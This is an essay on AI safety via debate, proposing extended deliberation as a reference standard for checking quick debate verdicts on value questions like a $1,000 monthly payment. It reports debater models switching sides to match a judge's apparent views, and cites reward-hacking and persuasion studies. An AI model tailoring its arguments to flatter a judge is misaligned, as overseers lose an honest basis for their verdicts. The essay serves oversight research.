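# Extended Deliberation as a Reference Standard for Quick AI Debate Verdicts

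## Background: AI debate, questions without checkable answers, and reference standards

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. Researchers study it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Someone who would never find the flaw in an expert-sounding answer may still recognise it once a second, equally capable system points it out. The debate verdict is the answer the judge gives right after reading or watching a short debate.

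Researchers can check a debate verdict on a question of fact against the correct answer, but a question of value has no checkable answer. For example, economists can estimate what it would cost the United States government to pay every adult $1,000 a month (roughly $3 trillion a year) and how many people would work less, but two people who accept every estimate can still disagree about whether the government should do it. One proposal is to check the verdict against extended deliberation, meaning hours to months of informed, structured consideration, in a group or alone. If people who spent a weekend considering the monthly payment reached the same conclusion as judges who spent ten minutes on a debate about it, that would be some reason to trust the judges' verdict. The strength of that reason depends on how closely the weekend group's conclusion matches reflective endorsement, which is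 what a person would accept after adequate information and thought. No published study appears to have directly compared quick debate verdicts with extended deliberation, so researchers who want to do so have to borrow methods from political science and medicine.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a game for training AI systems. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system does best by maximising its own chance of winning. In a debate on the monthly payment, one system might argue that a guaranteed income lets people leave a dangerous job. The other might reply that most of the money would go to people who don't need it, and the first might answer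 that taxes would take it back from high earners.

The hope that honest argument wins this game rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge has seen only one path through a large tree of possible arguments and replies. But if both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best arguments, so the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

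The paper states this mathematically. Let the judge be an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question *q*. A judge who checks a single system's argument *x* can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which make up the complexity class NP. Adding an opponent's reply *y* changes the form to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some opening argument survives every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With perfect play and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and their experiment was small. An image classifier given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified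 the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels.

The analogy depends on *H* getting the last step right. That is a reasonable assumption in the holiday example, since the judge can look up how long a passport takes. But the debate on the monthly payment may end in a statement such as "it is unfair to tax people who work in order to pay people who choose not to", which the judge cannot look up. Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also asked whether debate could talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. OpenAI's summary of *AI safety via debate* (2018) listed value-laden questions, where human biases play a role, among the things to test next.

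### Why most experiments avoid questions of value

Eight years on, few researchers have taken that up, because experimenters need a known answer to count how often the judge is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological claims for this reason in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They explain in an appendix that the topics on which people hold the strongest opinions often have no objective answer. A debate on such a topic might well change people's minds, they write, without necessarily improving their judgment.

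Suppose that 40 of 100 judges favour the monthly payment before the debate and 55 favour it afterwards. Each judge's initial opinion is the baseline view, and the change from there, here 15 percentage points overall, is the shift. The shift is the same whether the debate raised considerations that the judges had missed or the system arguing for the payment simply wrote better. The second explanation is realistic, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points by changing only the style of the arguments. They could call that effect a fault because their debates were about detective stories with known culprits.

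In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate on mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer, but they name "subjective value judgments" among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied such questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, running debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions with an AI model as the judge. Debaters won more often when defending the position they had held beforehand, and speaking second was an advantage. These findings are about persuasion, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not compute the judge's accuracy.

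The most detailed plan for relying on debate excludes value questions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting) for an AI system doing AI research inside a company. They limit it to conceptual and empirical research questions that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased on these. The plan needs human judges who are free of large systematic errors, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discusses how to establish this in a post presenting the same sketch. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' answers with the truth, though good results there may not carry over to other fields. Where the truth isn't available, the post proposes checking whether human judgement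 looks roughly reasonable and whether it shows known biases. Most educated people would find either verdict on the monthly payment roughly reasonable, so this is a weak test for that question.

### Where the idea of a deliberated check comes from

The idea of checking quick judges against slower ones goes back to Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted a definition of alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want, that did not depend on people's first answers. Those answers suffer from bias, missing knowledge and too little time to think. They suggest that alignment could mean matching the answer a person would give after being helped to avoid their biases and given all the knowledge in the world and as long as they like to think. They call this condition reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy that usually means a state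 in which a person's principles and particular judgements have been adjusted to fit each other. Nobody can observe the answer a person would give in this condition (also called the full-consideration attitude), and Irving and Askell doubt that the concept is well defined for real people. They also expect disagreement to persist even in reflective equilibrium, both between individuals and between cultures.

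Later, the essay makes a more practical suggestion in a list of questions for social scientists. To find out whether experimenters can tell good debate judges from bad ones, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, known experts, or "people given more time to think". The proposal to use extended deliberation as a check comes from this last comparison but claims more, because it uses deliberation to validate a verdict rather than to choose judges. Irving and Askell treat extra thinking time as something to test, and add that an experimenter would still need a source of truth to find out whether any such filter works.

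Irving and Askell were cautious because they think debate improves the judgments of people who are willing to correct a bias once someone reveals it, but worsens the judgments of people who welcome whatever supports their bias. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two groups, but don't know which side most people fall on. Six years later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still called for experiments with people to settle the question. The same worry applies to thinking time, because someone with a strong confirmation bias can spend a month collecting support for the view they started with.

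Two other checks need no deliberation. One uses partial knowledge of the truth. Irving and Askell mention a well-known experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants an employer ought to hire, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. Likewise, a verdict on the monthly payment should not depend on which system spoke first. This kind of check can reveal a bad verdict, but passing it doesn't show that a verdict is good.

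The other check is an ideal version of debate itself. The post by UK AISI describes a process called *M*, which would expand every argument and counterargument in the tree and put a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. *M* is far too large to run, so a short debate aims to reach the same result with much less computation. This already treats a slow procedure as a stand-in for the truth when judging a quick one. But *M* uses the same sort of judges as before, whereas extended deliberation tries to change what the judges know. If the judges in *M* all share a mistaken view of who would stop working after receiving $1,000 a month, that mistake will appear on every branch where it matters.

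### Reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate quick tests without knowing for certain which patients have the condition. They compare the quick test, called the index test, with a reference standard, which *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test* defines as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. *DiTA*, a paper about a database of such studies in physical therapy, gives the example of a torn knee ligament. A clinician can check for a tear by hand in a minute with Lachman's test. The best reference test is arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the joint with a camera. Lachman's test is less accurate, but it is cheap and painless enough to use on everyone. Researchers report the index test's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) and its specificity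 (the share of people without the condition who test negative).

Even the best available reference standard can be wrong, and its errors can greatly distort the measured accuracy of another test. Hartnack, Nilius and colleagues (2023), in *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, reanalysed results from 1,462 people who had taken a rapid antigen test for Covid-19 at a Swiss hospital site. The reference standard was PCR, a slower laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material. The antigen test detected 92 of the 141 people who tested positive by PCR, a sensitivity of about 65%. That figure treats the other 49 results as antigen test errors. When Hartnack and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed both tests to err, the antigen test's estimated sensitivity rose to 82.7%. The model put PCR's specificity at 97.7%, which is still very good. But around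 1,350 of the people tested were probably not infected, and a false positive rate of 2.3% among them yields about 30 false positives, enough to account for most of the 49 apparent misses. The new sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 66.8% to 100%, and Hartnack and colleagues note that no experiment can reveal the true value.

In this case the flawed standard made the quick test look worse than it probably was. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that a flawed standard can also make a test look better than it is. If the quick test and the standard are wrong about the same patients, those shared errors are counted as correct results.

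In AI debate, the debate verdict is the index test and extended deliberation is the proposed reference standard. The same two kinds of error can occur. A deliberating group may reach a wrong answer where the quick judges reached the right one, and the error is then attributed to the debate. Or the debaters and the briefing booklet may rely on the same faulty cost estimate for the monthly payment, so that the two procedures agree on a wrong answer. The comparison is weaker than in medicine in one respect, because a quick verdict and a deliberated view may not measure the same thing. A person can form a new opinion during deliberation as well as uncover an old one. In medicine, a patient either has the virus or does not, whatever the tests show, and the model used by Hartnack and colleagues assumes that both tests detect the same infection.

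### Three forms of extended deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite the respondents to an event, often a weekend long. Participants receive briefing materials that set out the main arguments on each side. They discuss the issue in small groups, each with a facilitator, and put the resulting questions to a panel of experts. At the end they fill in the same survey again, privately and without being asked to reach a consensus. For the monthly payment, a deliberative poll would yield the percentage in favour before and after, and the shift for each participant. It is the closest of the three forms to the before-and-after design of a debate experiment.

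A citizens' assembly lasts longer and ends in a collective decision. Organisers choose the members by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the assembly resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members meet over weeks or months, hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chair. It spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended a change, which voters later approved in a referendum. Members can also rewrite the question. An assembly on the monthly payment might recommend $600, or payments to parents only, and an experimenter would then have to decide whether that agrees with a debate verdict of "yes".

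In structured individual reflection, one person reconsiders a question over time by following a set procedure, without group discussion. There is no standard format. A plausible version for the monthly payment would have the person write down an answer and the reasons for it, then read the best case for the other side. A week later, they would consider a few related cases, such as whether the payment should go to someone who has never looked for work, or to a millionaire. They would then answer the original question again and explain any change. Because the person works alone, nobody can pressure them or dominate the conversation, but they also don't hear from people with relevant experience, such as having lived on $1,000 a month.

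## Defining what the deliberated view is meant to represent

Suppose 55 of 100 judges favour the monthly payment after a ten-minute debate, and 55 of 100 other people favour it after a weekend of deliberation. A researcher could read this match as support for three claims. The individual claim is that each judge would keep their verdict on reflection. The public claim is that most citizens would support the payment if they knew the facts and had time to think. The moral claim is that the government should make the payment.

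One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a judge called Maria votes yes because she thinks nobody should have to rely on a husband or a parent for money, and she would still think so after a year of study. Most informed citizens might oppose the payment because they would rather spend the $3 trillion on hospitals. Maria's verdict would then be the one she endorses on reflection, but not the one an informed public supports. Even if Maria and the majority agreed, both could be morally wrong. They might care too little about the future taxpayers who will have to repay the government's borrowing, and more information would not help if they already knew about that burden and didn't mind it.

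Matching percentages are especially weak evidence for the individual claim. Suppose the 100 judges themselves stayed for the weekend, and 20 of them moved from yes to no while 20 others moved from no to yes. The total would still be 55, but 40 judges would have changed their verdicts.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is mostly about the individual claim. Irving and Askell focus on one person's values because that problem is already hard enough, not because they think groups are unimportant. They set the moral claim aside. Philosophers dispute whether anything is good regardless of what people think of it, and nobody can yet train an AI system to aim at that kind of goodness. When the answer to a question depends on a disagreement between people, they would have the system choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or return the question to people for more deliberation. The monthly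 payment may well be such a question. If so, a 55% majority among the deliberators is better evidence that people disagree than that "yes" is the answer.

### The full-consideration attitude

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, give a mathematical form to the idea of what a person would think on reflection. They place a person's attitude to a policy, *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is complete opposition, 0.5 is neutrality and 1 is complete support. The full-consideration attitude, *A*∗, is where the same person would stand with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. They take it as an axiom that this attitude fits the person's own values and interests best. The appropriateness of an attitude is its closeness to *A*∗:

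appropriateness = 1 − |*A* − *A*∗|

It equals 1 when the two attitudes coincide and 0 when they lie at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 0.3 on the monthly payment and both finish a weekend of discussion at 0.5. Ana was against the payment because she believed most people would quit their jobs. The experts convince her few would, and with unlimited time she would have gone on to 0.7, so her appropriateness rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Ben's full-consideration attitude is 0.2. He thinks people who can work should do so and hears no reason to doubt it, but everyone else at his table likes the payment and he doesn't want to be the odd one out. His appropriateness falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

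A move from 0.3 to 0.5 brings a person closer to *A*∗ only if *A*∗ is above 0.4, the midpoint between the two answers. Luskin and colleagues accept that nobody can observe *A*∗. They note that even estimating it is tricky, though other political scientists have simulated the votes that people would cast with full information. For their own purposes, Luskin and colleagues only need to suppose that *A*∗ exists.

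Someone who wants to check a debate verdict needs more than that. Let *V* be the attitude a judge reports straight after the debate and *D* the attitude the same judge reaches after deliberation. Then

|*V* − *A*∗| ≤ |*V* − *D*| + |*D* − *A*∗|

An experiment can measure only the first term on the right. If the verdict is 0.60 and the deliberated view is 0.65, that term is 0.05. If deliberation reliably ends within 0.1 of the full-consideration attitude, the verdict is at most 0.15 from that attitude, which is a useful result. But if deliberation can end 0.4 away, the limit is 0.45, and the close match between the verdict and the deliberated view shows very little.

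Averages can hide individual errors. Suppose two people would hold attitudes of 0.2 and 0.8 after full consideration, but they talk each other into 0.5. Their average is right, yet each is off by 0.3. For groups, Luskin and colleagues therefore consider the standard deviation, a measure of spread, as well as the average. Here the standard deviation is 0 when it should be 0.3.

### Reflective equilibrium and ideal advisers

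The formula does not explain how a person would get to *A*∗, or why the attitude they would hold there deserves special respect. Two well-known philosophical accounts are relevant to both questions.

John Rawls proposed the method of reflective equilibrium in moral philosophy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with considered judgments, those they make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for principles that would explain those judgments, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing on reflection. Someone might start from the judgment that it is wrong to pay a healthy adult who refuses to work, and explain it by the principle that income should go to those who contribute. But that principle seems to deny income both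 to a woman who earns nothing because she looks after her disabled father and to a man who lives off an inheritance. The person might then count unpaid care as a contribution, or decide that they had only objected to paying people to be idle, not to idleness itself.

In a narrow equilibrium, the person only makes the opinions they started with more consistent. A wide equilibrium requires them to consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could do all of this. He compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals and said that this moved him closer to the ideal. A defender of deliberative polls could make the same claim about a weekend of deliberation. In his later work, Rawls also hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would reach the same political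 principles, each for their own reasons. For example, a devout Catholic might come to accept the monthly payment out of charity, and a libertarian might accept it because it is less intrusive than existing welfare programmes.

Ideal-adviser theories hold that what is good for me is what a fully informed version of me would want me to pursue (Norlin 1995). Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her, and a better-informed version of her would not want it. Irving and Askell's "reflective equilibrium" is at least as close to an ideal adviser as it is to Rawls's method.

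The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that our desires make things good for us should want to correct those desires. People put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a new battery would be pointless. Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing itself. Ice cream tasters clean their palates between flavours so that they respond to each flavour as it really is, and the people running the tasting don't need to know in advance which flavour ought to win. By the same reasoning, a briefing on the monthly payment lets people respond to the actual policy instead of an imagined one. This is a good reason to correct people's facts, but not to make them more generous or public-spirited, which some organisers of deliberation also hope to do.

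Sobel's argument is about what is good for the person choosing, though he believes it extends to reasons for action in general. A citizen judging the monthly payment also has to think about other people. Sobel had earlier raised a problem for the whole approach, which is that nobody can be fully acquainted with every life they might lead. Someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anybody. Similarly, nobody can know both how it feels to grow up counting on $1,000 a month and how it feels to receive the first payment at fifty.

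### Is there a single answer to approximate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given several reasons to doubt that a person's idealized attitudes can serve as an authoritative standard, though his own best guess has been that they determine what is valuable for that person.

There are many ways to idealize a person, and someone with truly full information would be nothing like an ordinary human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and cannot explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith. It is unclear whether this being has seen something precious or gone mad. Requiring that the idealization leave his values unchanged does not help, because on this theory the idealization determines what his values are. He could choose the procedure he currently prefers, but he may be torn between several.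 Choosing the one his idealized self would prefer is circular, like using the best voting system to pick the best voting system. It also means little if the person a procedure produces approves of it, since a thoroughly brainwashed person would approve of the brainwashing.

The order in which someone reads the material may also matter. Someone who reads a moving account of a mother escaping a dangerous job, and then an economist's analysis of the taxes required, might end up with a different view of the payment from someone who read them in reverse, however much both went on to read. Philosophers call this path dependence. A 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provides some evidence for a short-term version. The order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise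 in the topic reduced the effect.

Carlsmith's last objection is about authority. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What a person would think under certain conditions is a fact about the world, and the actual person still has to decide what to do about it.

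Each of these has replies, some from Carlsmith himself. Different idealizations may converge. If they don't, the concept may be vague but still useful, just as some people are definitely bald although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Different idealized Marias might disagree about whether the payment should be $800 or $1,000 but all agree that no one should go hungry. On this reply, reflection can rule out some answers without selecting one. The usefulness of *A*∗ then depends on the question, and the monthly payment is probably one of the harder ones.

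Rawls conceded that one person might reach several equilibria, depending on the starting judgments and the course of the reflection. His defenders answer that the method can give someone good grounds for a belief even if it doesn't lead everyone to that belief. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to the point where two lines of reflection diverged and asking whether one of the steps taken there was worse. If neither was, he concludes that both views may be equally justified. A person who knows about order effects can try to compensate for them, but an experimenter can do better by giving different groups the same material in different orders. If the groups reach very different views, there is no single deliberated view for the debate verdict to match.

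Philosophers who like this family of theories are still revising it. Michael Smith defended a prominent version in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says the earlier book was wrong about whether reason can criticise our most basic desires, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

The objection about authority matters less here than in ethics generally. Carlsmith is willing to treat his idealized selves as advisers and defer to them as much or as little as he chooses, and the deliberated view only needs to be advisory in this way to serve as a check on AI debate. If Maria says yes after the debate and no after a weekend of deliberation, the second answer gives her a reason to reconsider the first. She may still decide that her first answer was right and that the weekend wore her down.

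### Why deliberation might approximate it, and why it might not

The simplest reason for optimism is that deliberation gives people facts they lacked. Someone who opposes the monthly payment because they think it costs ten times what it does will, other things being equal, be closer to their full-consideration attitude once they know the real figure. Deliberation also exposes people to opposing reasons. Luskin and colleagues point out that most everyday political talk is between similar people who know little about the subject and avoid their disagreements. Randomly dividing a random sample into small groups can put a small-business owner next to someone who lives on disability benefits.

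Third, people can often recognise the reasons that moved them as good ones. In 2011, the Japanese government was considering a switch from its pay-as-you-go pension system to individual private funds. Among participants in a deliberative poll, support for the switch fell from 69% before deliberation to 29% afterwards. According to James Fishkin, they had realised that each of them would bear the investment risk of their own retirement. A participant who changed sides could state that reason and stand by it. Liu and colleagues found that writing style can also move verdicts, but few judges would defend a verdict by saying that the winning side had more impressive prose.

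This test is limited because misled people also think they had good reasons. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers believe they have discovered something, while an altruist who has not read it will think they have been brainwashed. A selective briefing booklet could mislead its readers about the monthly payment in the same way, even if every sentence in it was true.

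Discussion also changes attitudes through what Luskin and colleagues call social dynamics, as opposed to weighing the merits. People want approval and avoid disagreement, as Ben did, and they may follow whoever speaks with the most confidence. Across 21 deliberative polls, Luskin and colleagues found little of the polarization that such pressures should produce, which suggests that the participants were mostly weighing the merits. This result does not show how close any of them came to *A*∗, because a group could weigh the merits carefully and still share a false belief that none of its members could correct.

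Luskin and colleagues themselves expect a few days of discussion to undo only part of the effect of a lifetime of unequal information and selective news on people's attitudes. If they are right, even good deliberation usually stops somewhere between the baseline view and *A*∗. A debate verdict that moves further from the baseline in the same direction could then be better than the deliberated view but still count as an error.

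### Speaking for people who did not deliberate

In most versions of the comparison, the people who deliberate are not the judges who watched the debate, so their conclusions have to represent people who took no part in the deliberation. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that such conclusions cannot do this in the way their supporters often assume.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects to giving bodies such as citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls the power to make political decisions. Their appeal is that random selection makes the participants mirror the population, while deliberation filters out ignorance and haste. Lafont argues that this filtering makes the participants less representative. They resemble the public when they arrive, but by the time they leave they have learned so much that they are more like experts, and their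 views can be quite different from those of the people they supposedly represent.

Defenders may answer that the participants show what everyone else would have thought, but Lafont denies that any particular outsider can assume this. Suppose that 60% of the participants in a deliberative poll end up in favour of the monthly payment. The other 40% read the same booklet, heard the same experts and came to the opposite conclusion. Someone who stayed at home has no way of knowing which group they would have joined. They share values with some participants and not with others, and trusting both sides would make no more sense than following the advice of both Oxfam and the Chamber of Commerce on poverty. They could read the record of the discussion and decide who was right, but then they would be relying on their own judgment instead of the poll's result.

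This is a serious problem for the individual claim. If Maria votes no after the debate and 60% of the deliberators say yes, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. At most, a researcher can estimate how likely she would be to change her mind after deliberating, preferably from participants who started with similar views and values. If three in ten of them moved to yes, Maria has a reason to reconsider, but that is far from showing that she would change her mind.

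Lafont accepts that a well-run deliberative poll can show what the majority would think if people were informed and had the chance to form a considered opinion. She even recommends that minorities use such polls in politics to show a complacent majority that its position does not survive scrutiny. But she rejects calling the result the voice of the people when the actual people have not changed their minds.

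Another of her arguments counts against using a random sample to support the moral claim. If the aim is to find the best answer, there is no obvious reason for the group to mirror one country's population. Organisers might do better to include foreigners or specialists, or to exclude anyone with a stake in the outcome, as courts do when they select a jury. For the monthly payment, excluding people with a stake would rule out nearly every adult in the United States.

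Fishkin has replied to Lafont that outsiders need not follow a deliberating group blindly, because a well-run poll identifies the reasons behind a large change of opinion, as the Japanese one did, and anyone can examine them. He adds that a government has to decide one way or the other, so the choice is between a majority that reflects headlines and slogans and one that reflects a weekend of argument and balanced information. He compares this to a jury that votes once before the trial and again after it, and asks which vote should decide the case.

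The jury comparison is persuasive about public decisions, but it doesn't help with Maria, because a government needs a single pension system and citizens don't need to agree about it. Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to let everybody take part. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would be paid to discuss the issues in small groups, and he thinks online meetings with automated moderators could reduce the cost. If nearly everyone deliberated, the participants would have few absent people to represent. But Fishkin concedes that if only the keenest citizens turned up, their conclusions would reveal little about what the whole population would think.

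## Collecting the quick debate verdicts

A researcher can compare a debate verdict with a deliberated view only if both answer the same question, so the researcher has to design the debates around the deliberation from the start. The researcher chooses questions from the deliberation, copies their wording, records each judge's baseline view, shows the judge the debate, and then asks for the judge's view again.

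### Choosing the questions and copying their wording

A suitable question has strong arguments on both sides, since otherwise one debater may win just by having the easier side. The AI systems must also be willing to argue either side. In a trial run for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot refused to campaign for a tax policy and offered to compare several policies instead. The researchers reworded the policy, and the new version passed all ten tests. An experimenter using an existing deliberative poll can't reword the question, because the judges need to see the same wording as the deliberators. If a system refused to argue one side, the experimenter would have to change the debaters' instructions or drop the question.

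The relevant facts should also not have changed since people deliberated. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took its questions from older deliberative polls and left out topics such as immigration, where too much had changed. It kept the $1,000 monthly payment, which a sample of Americans had discussed in 2019. Even that choice is debatable, because $1,000 now buys noticeably less and most American adults received cash from the government during the pandemic. Holding the debates and the deliberation in the same few months would avoid the problem, but running a new deliberative poll costs far more than reusing an old one.

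The 2019 poll asked people how strongly they opposed or supported "cash grants of $1,000/month to all adults at least 18-years-old". Deliberative polls typically use a whole-number scale from 0 to 10 with a separate "no opinion" option, as *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes. Most debate experiments instead make judges choose between two answers, which loses information. Someone who moves from 1 to 4 on the monthly payment has changed her mind considerably, but she would vote no both times. The "no opinion" option is worth copying too. Without it, many people who have never thought about the payment will probably choose 5, and the researcher will mistake them for people who have considered it and are torn.

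### Recording the baseline view

Before the debate, each judge rates the proposal and states their confidence in that rating, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers need the baseline rating to calculate the shift and to compare judges with deliberators who started from similar views. Confidence helps separate settled opinions from guesses. In their 2026 experiments on scientific claims, Carro and colleagues found that human judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 75% when their confidence was at least 85. Researchers can't check confidence against accuracy in this way on a question of value, where high confidence may only mean that a person is stubborn.

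Judges who answer the same question twice may guess what the experiment is about. Some may then change their answer to be helpful, and others may keep it to look consistent. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political conversations with AI, told participants only at the end that it was measuring changes in attitude. A debate experiment can do the same, and can ask about several policies so that the important one stands out less. Carro and colleagues also told their judges not to look anything up, and excluded those who failed a simple question about what they had read.

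### Running the debate

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues used a debate format that is easy to copy. One AI model played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words each. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds. The researchers then made a second version of every debate with the order of the arguments swapped.

Carro and colleagues avoided the more natural format, in which the second debater replies to the first, because it had favoured the second speaker in their 2025 experiments on subjective questions. They had paired four models with one another, and the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in all but one of the pairings. The second speaker gets one more chance to attack and has the last word. Swapping the order afterwards doesn't work in this format, because each reply refers to the argument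 before it.

The researcher should also assign the sides. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers gave each model a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then let it choose which side to argue. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution would read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to hold, but they rarely changed sides without a description. If the debaters on the monthly payment learned that a judge was a fiscal conservative, both might want to argue against the payment. In 2026, the researchers assigned every position and told the debaters nothing about the judges' beliefs.

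The imbalance caused by a model's own views is harder to remove. The 2025 debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, so a model whose stated view favours the monthly payment may argue for it better than against it, whichever side comes first. A researcher can ask several models for their view of the payment, repeating the question in different words. The researcher can then pair models that disagree and have them swap sides. If every available model favours the payment, the researcher can only report this and treat a shift towards "yes" with some suspicion.

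### Who argued better, and what do you now support?

After the debate, the researcher could ask the judge which system argued better or which position she now supports. On a question of fact, the two verdicts usually match, since a judge who finds the case for an answer more convincing will normally believe that answer. They can differ more easily on a question of value. Maria could think the system opposing the monthly payment was quicker and better informed, and still support the payment because she cares most about people being able to leave a bad marriage.

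A public debate in 2019 shows how much such verdicts can differ. IBM's Project Debater, an AI system, argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion human debater. The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reported that 79% of the audience supported subsidies before the debate and 62% did afterwards. Natarajan won because the rules gave victory to whoever changed more minds, although most of the audience still disagreed with him. But when the organisers asked which side had better enriched the audience's knowledge, almost 60% named Project Debater and 20% named Natarajan, according to Synced (2019).

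Someone comparing this audience with a deliberative poll on preschool subsidies would use the 62%, because a deliberative poll also asks people what they support rather than who won. The comparison would still be poor, because the audience consisted of journalists, engineers and technology insiders.

Ratings of the debaters are also a bad substitute for the judge's own view because they depend heavily on what the judge thought beforehand. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann measured people's beliefs about eight claims, then had them rate arguments about those claims. The beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. The less persuasive side can even get better ratings. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views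 changed their opinions more than the other chatbots did, even though people trusted it less and thought it communicated worse. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that arguments that went against a model's own beliefs were less persuasive in debates, yet another AI model rated them clearer and more relevant.

Each judge's choice of winner is still worth recording because developers would use it to train the debaters. Suppose a fifth of the judges support the payment but say that the "no" side argued better. Even if their support matches the deliberated view exactly, training on their choice of winner would reward the "no" side. Each judge should state her own view before naming a winner, so that the choice doesn't influence her view.

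Judges give their verdicts right after a debate, and some of the change in their views may not last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of a persuasive chatbot's effect on participants remained a month after the conversation. If a debate raises support for the payment by 10 points and the effect fades at the same rate, about 4 points will be left after a month. Surveying both the judges and the deliberators again a month later would show whether any agreement between them had lasted.

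### Comparison arms

If judges move towards the deliberated view after a debate, the debate may not be the reason. They might have moved after reading a leaflet or thinking for ten minutes. To find out, the researcher randomly assigns some people to other activities, or arms, and asks them the same questions before and after.

| Arm | What people do between the two answers | What the comparison with debate isolates |
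|---|---|---|
| No debate | Watch a video on an unrelated subject | The whole effect of the debate, apart from any change caused by answering twice |
| Extra time alone | Think about the payment for as long as the debate lasts, and write down their reasons | The effect of hearing arguments, apart from having time to think |
| Balanced text | Read a neutral summary of both sides, as long as the debate | The effect of the contest between the debaters, apart from the information in it |
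| One-sided argument | Read one AI system arguing for a randomly chosen side | The effect of having an opponent |

Suppose average support for the payment starts at 4.5 in every arm. It ends at 4.6 with no debate, 4.8 after time alone, 5.4 after the balanced text and 5.5 after the debate. Of the one point gained in the debate arm, 0.1 would have happened anyway. Time to think accounts for another 0.2, the information for 0.6 and the contest for 0.1. If the deliberators also finish at 5.5, the average debate verdict matches theirs exactly, but the average after the balanced text is only 0.1 lower.

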